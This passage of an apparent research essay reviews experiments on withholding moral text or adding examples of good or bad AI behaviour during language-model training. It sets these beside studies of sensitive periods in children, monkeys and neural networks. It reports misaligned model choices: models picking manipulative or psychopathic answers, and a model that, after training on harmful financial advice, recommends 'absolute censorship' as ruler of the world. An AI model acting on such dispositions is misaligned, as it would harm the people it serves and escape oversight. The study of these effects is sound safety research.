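### After post-training, and on other tests

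All four models then got the same post-training. The filter still had an effect afterward, but its size depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as in the table, the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models on the article questions shrank from about 14 points to 6. The difference was 4 points with no such instruction and about 10 when the prompt only told the model that it was an AI assistant.

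The model with bad examples changed the most. It was the worst of the four as a base model but ended up behaving better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early in training may be easier to correct later. If so, a base model's score is a poor predictor of how the model will eventually behave, and removing bad text may have a drawback that appears only when somebody tries to train the model to behave well.

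Filtering made the model look better on another test, but a personality test showed a possible drawback. In one question, someone asks the AI whether it is all right to destroy another person's business in revenge. Two of the four answers suggest something peaceful, and the other two suggest hacking or spreading rumours. When both were base models, the filtered model chose answers associated with manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy more often than the unfiltered model. Its scores were also closer to chance, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the model having little idea how an "AI system" should behave.

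Removing a tenth of the text hardly changed general ability, as measured by seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The unfiltered model averaged 0.49 and the filtered one 0.48. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of handling individual letters in words, which has no obvious connection to AI. Each model was trained only once, so this drop could easily be due to chance.

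Good behaviour learned in pretraining persisted after further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. But when the team trained the models on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical or financial advice, all four became more broadly misaligned. After training on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

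We can infer little from this experiment about what would happen without moral text. The filtered model lacked stories about one kind of character, but it was trained on text about lying, loyalty, theft and revenge among humans, and could have used that text to predict how an AI would act. A model trained without moral text would lack the material for judging any character.

### Leaving out abusive text

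*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that leaving out bad text can make a model harder to improve. The team trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points and trained two models for each mixture.

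Base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, but they were also better at identifying toxic statements. A moderate amount of 4chan text even improved their scores on a general knowledge test.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

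$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and 1 means it shares its direction completely with another concept. The team tested the idea on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As the team added examples of them, their entanglement dropped towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

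Suppose a model has seen little abusive text and stores "insult" in nearly the same direction as "strong emotion". Pushing it away from insults will also make it worse at writing about grief. A model that has seen plenty of abusive text may store the two separately, so someone can suppress insults without affecting strong emotion.

The results from the language models fitted this account reasonably well. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, components that combine information from different words. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained with none. But the model trained with 4chan text had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate, and those are the heads that matter for the next step.

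The team then pushed the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generated text. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on none, but too much 4chan text made the steered models worse again. Li and colleagues chose 25% 4chan text to make sure they went past the best amount, and they don't recommend using that much.

The model trained without 4chan was therefore more polite at first, but it had a vaguer concept of abuse and was harder to make less toxic afterwards. This resembles the post-training result for the model with bad examples, although Li and colleagues steered their models' internal activity and Tice and colleagues used further training. It is also a reason not to judge a filter by the base model alone. But toxicity here was measured by an automatic rating tool, which would probably not flag a polite letter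 that persuades a widow to sign away her house, so a clear concept of toxicity is a small part of what a model needs to learn about morality.

### Models that have read only old text

Models trained only on old text lack a much larger part of moral discussion, including all of the past century's arguments about women's work, race, homosexuality and the punishment of children. They still output plenty of moral opinions, based on the text they were trained on. This can be called substitution, because the remaining text supplies different answers from the ones the missing text would have supplied.

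Kocur's models show the process with facts. In three examples, the largest model gave fluent answers based on the closest material it had learned. Given a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall to complete, it put the event in 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as one between dynasties. It placed the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 in 1830 or 1831, when there was an earlier uprising that its training data could have covered.

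*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on moral questions, between GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. Both models had to complete sentences adapted from old opinion-poll questions by giving a verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household.

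The models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 items. Talkie said that spanking a misbehaving child is justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, and that interracial marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences disturb harmony. These are recognisable moral views backed by reasons, and they don't suggest that the model can't tell right from wrong. People who chatted with Talkie often noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted it when judging particular groups.

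The score of 10 out of 12 overstates how much the two models' answers differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics, some of them because public opinion had changed so much. Whether Talkie's answers represent opinion in its period is also hard to show. The team compared its answers to eight of the questions with the oldest available poll results, all from after 1930, and five matched, where coin flips would match about four. Talkie was trained on what people printed and libraries kept, which is a biased sample of what people thought.

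Models also learn prejudice from old text. Kocur's largest model wrote 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts taken from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced, which is too few for a precise rate. When a prompt mentioned "the Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish innkeeper. The training data still contained such writing, but the filter had removed later criticism of it.

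### How far the cutoff explains the difference

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the text's dates, because Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, post-training and style. Many of GPT-5.5's moral positions may come from post-training. It often avoided taking a side at first, so Yakura and colleagues had to restrict its answers. Talkie's developers also released a model with the same design and training budget, trained on modern web text. Asking that model the same questions would be much closer to a controlled test, but Yakura's team didn't do so.

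Another problem is that old text is often garbled, because software has to read most of it from scans. Kocur picked 20 passages to correct by hand and had to give up on 9, mostly because the software had mixed up columns or joined fragments of different articles. Such errors may make a model trained on old text reason badly, regardless of the period the text comes from.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test written in modern English, TypewriterLM scored 36% and a smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 66%. Luo and colleagues removed the questions that depended on modern life and rewrote 2,048 of the rest in the style of around 1800, for example by changing cookies to biscuits baking at the hearth. TypewriterLM rose to 40% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54%. The gap narrowed from 30 points to 14, so more than half of it came from the wording. A model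 trained without moral text might likewise do badly on a moral questionnaire because the phrasing is unfamiliar.

Post-training is also a problem, because conversations written by a modern assistant would reintroduce modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues addressed this by building example answers almost entirely from words in a historical source passage. Turning a morally filtered base model into an assistant would require a similar precaution.

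Despite these weaknesses, the old-text models cast doubt on the prediction that a moral ablation would leave a model with no moral leanings. Its leanings would depend on the text that remained. If the filter removed moral essays but kept advertising, the model's answer to a question about a found wallet might be that the finder deserves a treat. If the filter kept contracts and court records, the answer might be that the wallet belongs to its owner, with a penalty cited. The model might also score near chance, as in the personality test. Researchers would then need to find out whether it had no consistent answer or had learned one from an unexpected source, which they couldn't determine from a single average.

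### Moral judgement in base models

Models can get moral judgements from the remaining text only if they learn such judgements in pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) presents good evidence that they do. The study had four base models mark claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false.

When simply asked, the base models did much worse than models trained as assistants. Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than chance. The team then used a method that searches for a coherent set of answers, or labels, without using any from humans. It starts with a few random labels and keeps proposing new ones. A set scores well if the model can easily predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The method usually keeps changes that raise the score, and sometimes accepts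 others so that it doesn't get stuck.

With this method, all four base models agreed with human judgements on at least 81% of the 2,024 claims, more often than the assistants did when asked directly. On a second set of questions, about everyday morality, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%. The gains were smaller on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant, where Llama-3.1-8B improved from 52% to 60%.

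The models had therefore learned a lot of moral judgement before anyone gave them feedback on their behaviour. They still had human teaching, because the web is full of people telling one another what they should have done. Some of the everyday cases came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and similar posts may well have been in the pretraining data. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn the same judgements from thrillers, statutes and jokes after a filter removed the advice.

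Researchers testing a base model trained without moral text should use the same search for coherent answers on that model and an unfiltered one, then compare the results. If the filtered model did no better than chance on plain questions, that would not show that it had learned nothing about morality. Llama-3.1-8B also did little better than chance on plain questions, though no moral text had been removed from its training data. Even the comparison would measure only moral judgement, not conduct.

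## Sensitive periods in children and in neural networks

Deprivation may do more harm at one age than at another. If language models had a similar sensitive period for moral text, a developer who left such text out at the start of training could not make up for it by adding some later. People who discuss sensitive periods often confuse three claims. To see the difference, suppose a boy hears nothing about lost property until he is ten, when a teacher starts telling him stories about people who return wallets.

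- Early input matters more. The same stories would have influenced him more at two than they do at ten.
- Late input cannot repair the lack. However many stories he hears from now on, he will never treat a lost wallet quite as other children do.
- A biological timetable closes the window. His brain got worse at learning such things at a certain age because it was maturing, regardless of what he had heard.

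The boy might learn slowly at ten but still catch up. Early input would then matter more, but the effects of missing it wouldn't be permanent. Or he might never catch up because he has spent years keeping whatever he finds, and that habit interferes with learning from the stories. Late input would then fail even though no developmental window had closed.

A sensitive period is a stage when experience has unusually strong and lasting effects. It is called a critical period if missing the experience causes permanent loss. Nelson and colleagues say imprinting probably has a critical period. A duckling follows a moving thing that it sees soon after hatching, but if nothing appears in time, it never imprints. They class the period for forming a secure attachment to a carer as sensitive rather than critical. They also expect complex abilities to have several overlapping periods, because the brain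 circuits involved mature at different times. So even children are unlikely to have a single period for learning values.

### The age at which Romanian children joined a family

In the English and Romanian Adoptees study, children adopted before they were six months old had IQs indistinguishable from those of the UK adoptees, while children adopted later scored significantly lower. Virtually all the children with lasting over-friendliness, quasi-autism, inattention or severe cognitive impairment had been adopted after that age. The exact cutoff may not mean much, since Ames and Carter, studying another group of Romanian adoptees, found lower IQs in those adopted after four months.

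Children in the Bucharest trial were between 6 and 30 months old when they entered foster care, so the trial can't test for a cutoff at six months. Its results suggest that the cutoff differs by outcome. Foster care improved growth and reduced repetitive movements most when it began before 12 months. The cutoff was 15 months for language, 20 months for social skills as rated by teachers at age eight, and 24 months for secure attachment and for IQ at four and a half. Foster care also reduced psychiatric symptoms and helped children get along with their peers, but the age of placement made no detectable difference to these two benefits.

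These ages are weaker evidence than the trial's main results because the team randomized which children went to foster care, but not their age at placement. Children placed early might therefore have differed in other ways from those placed late.

Several of the timing effects also disappeared. At ages 8 and 12, a fostered child's IQ no longer depended on when foster care had begun, although the fostered children still had higher IQs at 12 than the care-as-usual group.

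Vanderwert, Zeanah and colleagues (2015), in *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*, found a similar change in the brain's electrical activity. They measured alpha activity, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second that tends to make up more of the total activity as children mature. At age 8, children placed in foster care before 24 months matched children who had always lived with families, while those placed later looked like the care-as-usual group. At 12, age of placement made no significant difference. Alpha activity made up 42% of the total in the fostered children, 44% in the family-reared children and 37% in the care-as-usual group.

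Between the two tests, children placed later tended to gain more alpha activity, as we would expect if they were catching up. But only 35 fostered children had usable recordings at both ages, and the link between age at placement and the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. We can also infer little from a resting brain rhythm about how a child treats other people.

### Age at rescue or length of deprivation

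Ho and King (2021), in *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, point out that studies of institutions have trouble separating the timing of deprivation from its duration. The arithmetic is simple:

$$\text{length of deprivation} = \text{age at rescue} - \text{age at entry}.$$

The Romanian adoptees had typically entered institutions soon after birth, so their age at adoption nearly equaled the length of their deprivation. A child adopted at 24 months had missed family care in infancy, when it may matter most, and had also gone without it for 24 months. Late-adopted children would do worse even if each month in an institution did equal harm at any age. To separate the effects of age and length of deprivation, researchers would need to compare children who spent their first year in an institution with children who spent only their second year there.

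Children rescued later also have less time to recover before they are tested. By age four and a half, a child placed with a family at 10 months has had 44 months of family life, while a child placed at 30 months has had 24, or about 55% as much. By age twelve, the figures are 134 and 114 months, so the later-placed child has had about 85% as much. Timing effects that fade between these ages could therefore come from the shrinking relative difference in family life rather than from a sensitive period.

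These results support the claim that early care matters more than later care, though they can't settle how much of the effect is due to age. They also suggest that late care can repair some of the harm, but over-friendliness and other problems lasted into the adoptees' twenties.

### Monkeys that recovered with younger partners

Whether late input can repair a lack may depend on the kind of input. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes attempts to rehabilitate rhesus monkeys that had spent their first six months without any contact with other monkeys.

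Putting monkeys that had been isolated for six months with normal monkeys of their own age did little good. Over eight months of testing, the isolated monkeys explored, approached others and played far less than the normal ones, which often attacked them without provocation. From about the fifth month of testing, the isolated monkeys began to play a little, but only with each other. Monkeys isolated for a year recovered even less. If the research had stopped there, the monkeys isolated for six months would have seemed to have missed a critical period.

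Harlow and Suomi suspected that isolated monkeys had been given the wrong companions. Monkeys of the same age were company, but contact with them was not safe. Isolated monkeys that had lived with heated, cloth-covered dummies had contact without company and developed only clumsy play. A normal three-month-old, however, clings to others instead of attacking them, and its play becomes more complicated as it grows. They therefore paired four males that had been isolated until the age of six months with four normal three-month-old females.

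At first, the isolated monkeys huddled in a corner, and the younger ones went over and clung to them. Within a week of sessions in a small cage, the isolated monkeys were clinging back, and within two weeks they were joining in play. By the age of one, they explored, moved about and played about as much as their partners, and had almost stopped rocking and repeating movements.

The males wrestled and mock-bit, as young males normally do. Their female partners only played chasing games, so the males can't have learned rough play just by copying them. Company seems to have triggered some of their behaviour without providing an example of it, as cold triggers fur growth in Yudkowsky's analogy.

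Some female monkeys raised in isolation later improved as mothers. Harlow and Suomi describe how such mothers ignored or attacked their first babies, and in several cases killed them. But some babies kept trying to cling, and their mothers gradually stopped resisting. From the fourth month on, these mothers punished their babies less than normal mothers did, and they looked after later babies adequately or well, though their sexual behaviour remained abnormal.

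Harlow and Suomi reported on only four recovered monkeys, and only to about a year old, before anyone could see how they would mate or raise young. They also left open how late such treatment could begin. Even so, their experiment is a reason not to infer permanent loss from the failure of one remedy. Romanian adoptees who did not fully recover in ordinary families might have done better with help designed for them.

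### What closes a window

Brain development follows something like a timetable. Ho and King report that synaptic pruning, in which the brain removes little-used connections, peaks between the ages of 2 and 10. Nelson and colleagues note that researchers have identified molecular brakes that help end critical periods, and have found ways to lift some of them. But experience also affects the timing. Ho and King suggest that some sensitive periods need particular input before they can begin, and Nelson and colleagues raise the possibility that deprivation prolonged the sensitive period for some Bucharest children.

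The neuroscientist Yoichi Sugita kept infant Japanese macaques from seeing any faces for between six months and two years. In photographs, they could then tell individual people apart as well as individual monkeys. For the next month, Sugita let some of them see human faces and others monkey faces. They soon specialized in the kind they had seen and had marked difficulty telling apart faces of the other kind. This narrowing seems to have begun only when the monkeys first saw real faces, even in those that were already two years old, which a timetable based on age alone would not explain.

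### Networks trained on blurred pictures

Artificial networks have no maturing tissue, so any sensitive period they show must have another cause. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) looked for such a period in a network that sorted small pictures into ten categories. The researchers blurred the pictures at the start of training, as a cataract blurs a baby's sight, then switched to sharp ones. The network then trained on sharp pictures for 160 more epochs (passes through the training pictures), however long the blur had lasted.

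The network recovered if the blur ended early enough, but if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's error rate stayed higher, at up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures.

Achille and colleagues could also separate the timing of deprivation from its length, which the Romanian studies could not. They blurred the pictures for 40 epochs but varied when the blur began. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, when the network was learning fastest, and little or none when it began late. Experimenters had found a similar pattern in kittens by covering one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

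The network recovered fully from a period of upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did cause lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learned nothing about pictures from noise, but learned from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail. Misleading input did more harm than input with no useful information, so even this network offers little support for the idea that omission is the worst early harm.

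To see what changed inside the network, they tracked its Fisher information. This measures how much the network's predictions would change if someone nudged its parameters slightly. They used a total over all the parameters,

$$\text{Fisher information} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and the expression inside the bars says how steeply the probability of that label changes with each parameter. A high value means that the predictions depend heavily on the exact settings of the connections.

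Fisher information rose sharply early in training, then fell as performance levelled off. The damage done by a period of blurred pictures followed nearly the same curve. With blurred pictures, the strongest connections formed in the top layer. They shifted to the middle layers, where a normally trained network has them, if sharp pictures were introduced early, but hardly moved if sharp pictures were introduced late.

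Developers often make each adjustment to a network smaller as training goes on, which could by itself produce a sensitive period. But the effect also appeared when Achille and colleagues kept the adjustment size fixed. This network had nothing like a biological timetable, yet early input mattered more and late input did not repair the damage.

### Competition between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a similar effect in a network whose layers only multiply and add, which makes it simple enough to analyse with equations. The network has two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and sums their outputs. When they blocked pathway B early in training, pathway A learned everything, and B contributed almost nothing even after they unblocked it. Blocking B late in training made no noticeable difference.

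The reason is a head start. Suppose that each pathway has $D$ layers and that all its layers are equally strong, with strength $a$ in pathway A and $b$ in pathway B. If the network has to learn a feature of size $S$, the layers in B grow at a rate proportional to

$$b^{D-1}\left(S - a^D - b^D\right).$$

The term in brackets is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. If A has already learned the whole feature, the bracket is zero and B stops growing. Depth increases the stronger pathway's advantage. With four layers, if A has a strength of 1 and B has a strength of 0.1, A's layers grow a thousand times as fast as B's.

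Pathway B can still learn. When Kleinman and colleagues permanently removed one feature from A, B learned that feature as soon as they unblocked B. It didn't learn the other features because A had already learned them, which left no error for B to correct.

They also found that training a network on one task could harm its performance on a later one, if a brittle rule from the first task fitted the later training data well enough. A model might similarly learn from early text that people return wallets when somebody is watching. If nearly all the later stories have witnesses, the rule keeps predicting correctly, so training does little to replace it with a better one. Adding more stories like these would do little to help. The model would need stories in which the finder is alone.

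### Language models that learned a second language late

Today's language models are much larger than these networks and learn from text, so their sensitive periods, if they have any, may be quite different. People generally learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, but they seldom forget their first language if they move abroad as adults. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models share either pattern.

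They trained two types of model, each with about 130 million parameters, on English and either German or Finnish. Some models trained on both languages from the start, while others finished all their German or Finnish before English. Each model trained on 600 million tokens of each of its languages, six times over, so the models that started English later had as much of it as the others.

The models that started English late learned it as well as those that started early, or slightly better. Even after 48 passes through the first-language data, they showed no sign of being less able to learn English. But they forgot the first language rapidly after the switch, whereas adult emigrants keep theirs.

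Constantinescu and colleagues then created a window artificially. After the first language, they added a penalty for changing the parameters that it relied on most, which they identified using Fisher information:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on English} + \lambda \times \text{change in those parameters}.$$

When the penalty strength $\lambda$ was high enough, the models kept their first language but learned English badly, and their English eventually stopped improving despite extra training. The models therefore showed both human patterns only after the experimenters had made them less able to change.

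This result refutes the view that any successful learner must eventually become resistant to change. It is also consistent with a biological timetable in people, but the team treats it as weak evidence for one because a child's brain differs from these models in many other ways.

The results may also differ so much from those of the blurred-picture experiment because German is useful preparation for English, whereas blurred pictures teach a network to ignore detail. The model that learned English late had not been deprived of language. A closer counterpart to a deaf child who meets sign language late would be a model whose first training data contained no human language. Constantinescu and colleagues came close to this when they started one model on program code, in an experiment with only 100 million tokens of each language. That model scored higher on an English grammar test than most of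 the models that had started on another human language, although such differences may be due to chance.

### Safety data from the start, later or never

Language models form moral concepts early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers to find six kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, in models' internal activity. In a model with saved versions from early pretraining, the six were already distinct but related in those versions. But a model that learns something early from text it sees throughout training might have learned it just as well later, so this result doesn't show that models have a sensitive period.

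*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) directly varied when models began training on safety data. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. All the models trained on ordinary pages that a filter had rated safe. The team made the safety data by rewriting harmful pages to explain the danger or turning them into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. One model got this data from the beginning, one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never got it.

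In some versions, the team also inserted a marker into harmful text. During generation, the program could then compare several possible continuations and drop those where the model assigned the marker a high probability of coming next. The best time to start depended on whether the team used this safety check and on what they tested.

| Test of harmful responses | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, with the safety check |
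|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After training as an assistant | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After further training on school mathematics | After about 20% | From the beginning |
| Against requests designed to defeat safeguards | Little difference | After 20% or 60% |

If a window closed early in training, starting safety data at the beginning should have worked best in every case. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety data can teach it more than shallow rules. They also hypothesize that the safety check, by contrast, benefits from an early start because it relies on a firm association between the marker and harmful text, which the model then has longer to learn.

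Here too, the models differed in both when they started on mixed data and how much of it they saw. The model that started at the beginning trained on 600 billion tokens of mixed data, the one that started after 20% of training saw 480 billion, and the one that started after 60% saw 240 billion. More safety data did not consistently make a model safer, so amount can't be the whole explanation. But a larger amount might help while an early start hurts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by giving every model the same 100 billion tokens of mixed data and changing only when in training the model sees them.

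With ordinary generation, the model that never got safety data was the least safe base model. Damage to its general ability is unlikely to be the reason, because the model averaged 36.1% on seven tests of general ability and the others averaged between 35.6% and 37.2%. The model had missed the refusals and explanations of harm as well as the harmful subject matter, so either gap could be the reason. To isolate the effect of missing the harmful subject matter, researchers would need another model that got that material without any refusals or explanations.

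### Good examples at the end of training

The best evidence that late text can be enough comes from Tice and colleagues, who added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems at different stages of training. They gave one model about 5.5 billion tokens of this text throughout pretraining and midtraining, and another about 500 million tokens only in midtraining. A third got the same 500 million in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching examples.

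| When the good examples came | Base model | Post-trained, no added instruction | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Final stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Before post-training, the model given examples only in midtraining did slightly better than the one given examples throughout, with less than a tenth of the text. After post-training, it kept about half of the benefit when the prompt had no instruction about behaviour, and about four-fifths when the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model given examples in the final stage kept nearly all of the benefit in both cases. The last two models got the same examples, so the amount can't explain the difference between them.

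Bad examples also had a larger effect when they came late. A base model trained on them in the final stage chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained on them throughout. After post-training without an added instruction, the figures were 46% and 27%, and only the model given bad examples late did worse than one that had never had any.

These results resemble the case of the language model that forgot German more than they resemble childhood. Text late in training can supply what earlier text lacked, but it can also undo what the model had already learned. The results don't show that early examples are useless, because no model received good examples only at the start of training. Training a model that way would test whether the effects of early examples survive hundreds of billions of tokens about other things.

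### Which claim holds for which learner

Early care probably matters more than later care for children, at least for attachment, language and some other abilities, although the Romanian studies can't fully separate the effects of a child's age from those of the length of deprivation. Early input clearly mattered more than later input in the image network, where the experimenters held the length of the blur constant. There is no comparable result for language models. They learned a second language just as well when it was introduced late, and the best time to add safety data depended on the test.

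Children and isolated monkeys recovered more than early results suggested, though children often recovered only in part. The claim that later input can't repair the effects of deprivation is therefore too strong for both. The claim fits the image network best, if the images stayed blurred for long enough. In language models, late examples changed behaviour a great deal, and most of the change could survive post-training.

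A biological timetable partly explains some sensitive periods in animals and people, especially in vision and language. The studies of social deprivation don't establish such a timetable for values. Language models have no biological timetable, and their nearest equivalent is a schedule, controlled by developers, for how much each training step adjusts the model. Developers usually make these adjustments smaller as pretraining goes on, but Tice and colleagues made them larger again for midtraining, which may have helped the model learn from the late examples.

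None of these experiments withheld moral text in general and then supplied it late. Researchers could train a model on filtered text, add the missing moral text during midtraining, and compare that model with one that had the moral text throughout. If the first model caught up in both judgement and conduct, there would be no reason to think it had missed a sensitive period. If it didn't, they should try different text before concluding that it was too late, just as Harlow and Suomi tried younger companions.

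## Innate drives: what a child brings to experience and a model does not

A newborn cries when it is alone and calms down when somebody picks it up, before anyone could have taught it to prefer company. Preferences like this are innate drives. Yudkowsky's fur-coat analogy implies that a good upbringing works only on a learner that has the right innate drives, and Steven Byrnes has tried to describe those drives and how they work in more detail.

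### A system that learns and a system that rewards

Steven Byrnes, who came to AI safety in 2021 after a career in physics (*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*), divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a person's whole understanding of the world. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely genetic. It contains very little understanding, but it supplies the rewards that determine which desires the learning system develops.

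Hunger is a simple example of an innate drive. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to undernourishment. They produce the feeling of hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, and reduce growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. He thinks similar circuits produce social wants, such as the wish to be liked by people we admire. Studies of rodents have found groups of hypothalamic neurons that control inborn social reactions, but the human circuit for wanting to be liked is still a hypothesis.

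Social drives are harder to build than hunger. Genes can connect a nutrient sensor to a reward, but they can't contain a sensor for "Rita thinks I'm stupid", because a person has to learn who Rita is. So the steering system must start from crude cues.

Byrnes illustrates this with a speculative account of imprinting in geese. A simple detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like. From about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the detector's signal trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and the gosling gets a reward for being near what it learned to recognise. This is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

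### Raising an AI in a loving family

If Byrnes is right, raising an AI in a loving family won't be enough to give it good values. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm rules, and that these attempts often end in serious injury. A good outcome requires suitable social instincts as well as suitable experience, and nobody yet knows how to program those instincts.

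Byrnes thinks childhood matters, and he cites Romanian orphanages as an extreme case. If an AI had human-like social instincts, he thinks raising it in a loving family would probably work, though it might be impractical. A program that learned a thousand times faster than a brain could get through twenty years of experience in about a week, unless it had to spend thousands of hours talking with people at their speed. Byrnes suggests it could watch videos of people instead. He thinks people do most of their social learning by watching others, whereas Aydin and colleagues think people acquire empathy by taking part in social life.

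The AI researcher Scott Viteri argued in an online essay that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. Viteri imagined training an AI in a way that matched a human childhood in every relevant respect, perhaps with a loving mother and other children to play with. Viteri reasoned that networks which perform well tend to learn similar concepts, and that values are built from concepts, so values may converge too. Viteri even expected octopuses capable of inventing today's AI to have fairly human values, because they would first have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale.

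Byrnes replied that an environment becomes training data only when something turns situations into rewards or errors. Viteri had written that the AI might have to learn to play well with its peers. Byrnes pointed out that children don't have to, and that most of them learn because they want to play, a desire that comes from the child's brain. He described a robot that has the same family as a human child but wanders around the home until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years and learns only chess.

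To see why the same events can teach different things, suppose an infant cries and its father comes in and picks it up.

| What produces the reward or error | What a learner in the infant's place could learn |
|---|---|
| Failing to predict the next sound or image | Footsteps usually follow crying |
| Being held | Cry when alone |
| Having a quiet room | Don't cry |

The difference also shows in how the two kinds of training adjust a model's parameters $\theta$. In simplified form,

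$$\text{prediction: } \Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{what came next}), \qquad \text{reward: } \Delta\theta \propto R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{action taken}).$$

Prediction training makes whatever came next more probable. Reward training makes the learner's own action more probable if the reward $R$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. For an infant, an inborn drive determines $R$, not the father's visit itself. For a machine, a programmer has to determine it.

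Viteri suggested training an AI to predict. Byrnes objected that if a mother began "How are", such an AI would finish her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It would also predict "I'm hungry" when other people were likely to say it, not when it needed food itself. If the programmers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people do.

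Viteri then proposed having several language models exchange messages while learning to predict text. A model that misled the others would lose their help, so this setup should favour honesty. Byrnes answered that these models would already have trained on vast amounts of internet text, which no child does. He also denied that good communication leads to kindness, since some people without a conscience communicate very well. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

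They disagreed partly about words. Viteri counted the training procedure as nurture, and that procedure includes the rule Byrnes wanted specified. Byrnes is right that we can't tell what an AI would learn from a family until we know that rule. But once the rule is fixed, as it is in a data ablation, differences in the data can still have large effects.

### A want without its normal object

Byrnes's account suggests one way to understand why some neglected children are as friendly to strangers as to their carers. These children may still want company, but that drive may never have become attached to particular people in the usual way, much as a gosling can follow a boot instead of its mother.

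An infant whose carer doesn't come is distressed each time it cries, so the carer's absence keeps affecting what it learns. A language model in pretraining has no comparable drive. It gets a prediction error only on text in its training data, so if a filter removes every conversation between friends, the missing conversations produce no error. The model learns to continue the text that remains, as the models trained on old books did when they substituted older opinions for modern ones. If filtering harms a model much less than neglect harms a child, which was one of the possibilities in the invented table of scores, this would be one reason.

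This is only an interpretation, and others are plausible. For example, the children may have learned a sensible strategy. Where staff change every day, a toddler who approaches every adult will probably get more attention than one who waits for a favourite. Byrnes's speculative account of shyness would also fit. He suggests that an unfamiliar adult triggers fear by default, but that the fear subsides if the child has learned to expect comfort. A child whom dozens of adults have fed and changed might come to expect comfort from all adults. A model could similarly learn misleading lessons from the experience it gets.

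Another possibility is that deprivation changes the drive itself. Some children in institutions were withdrawn and didn't seek anyone out, which suggests their desire for company was impaired.

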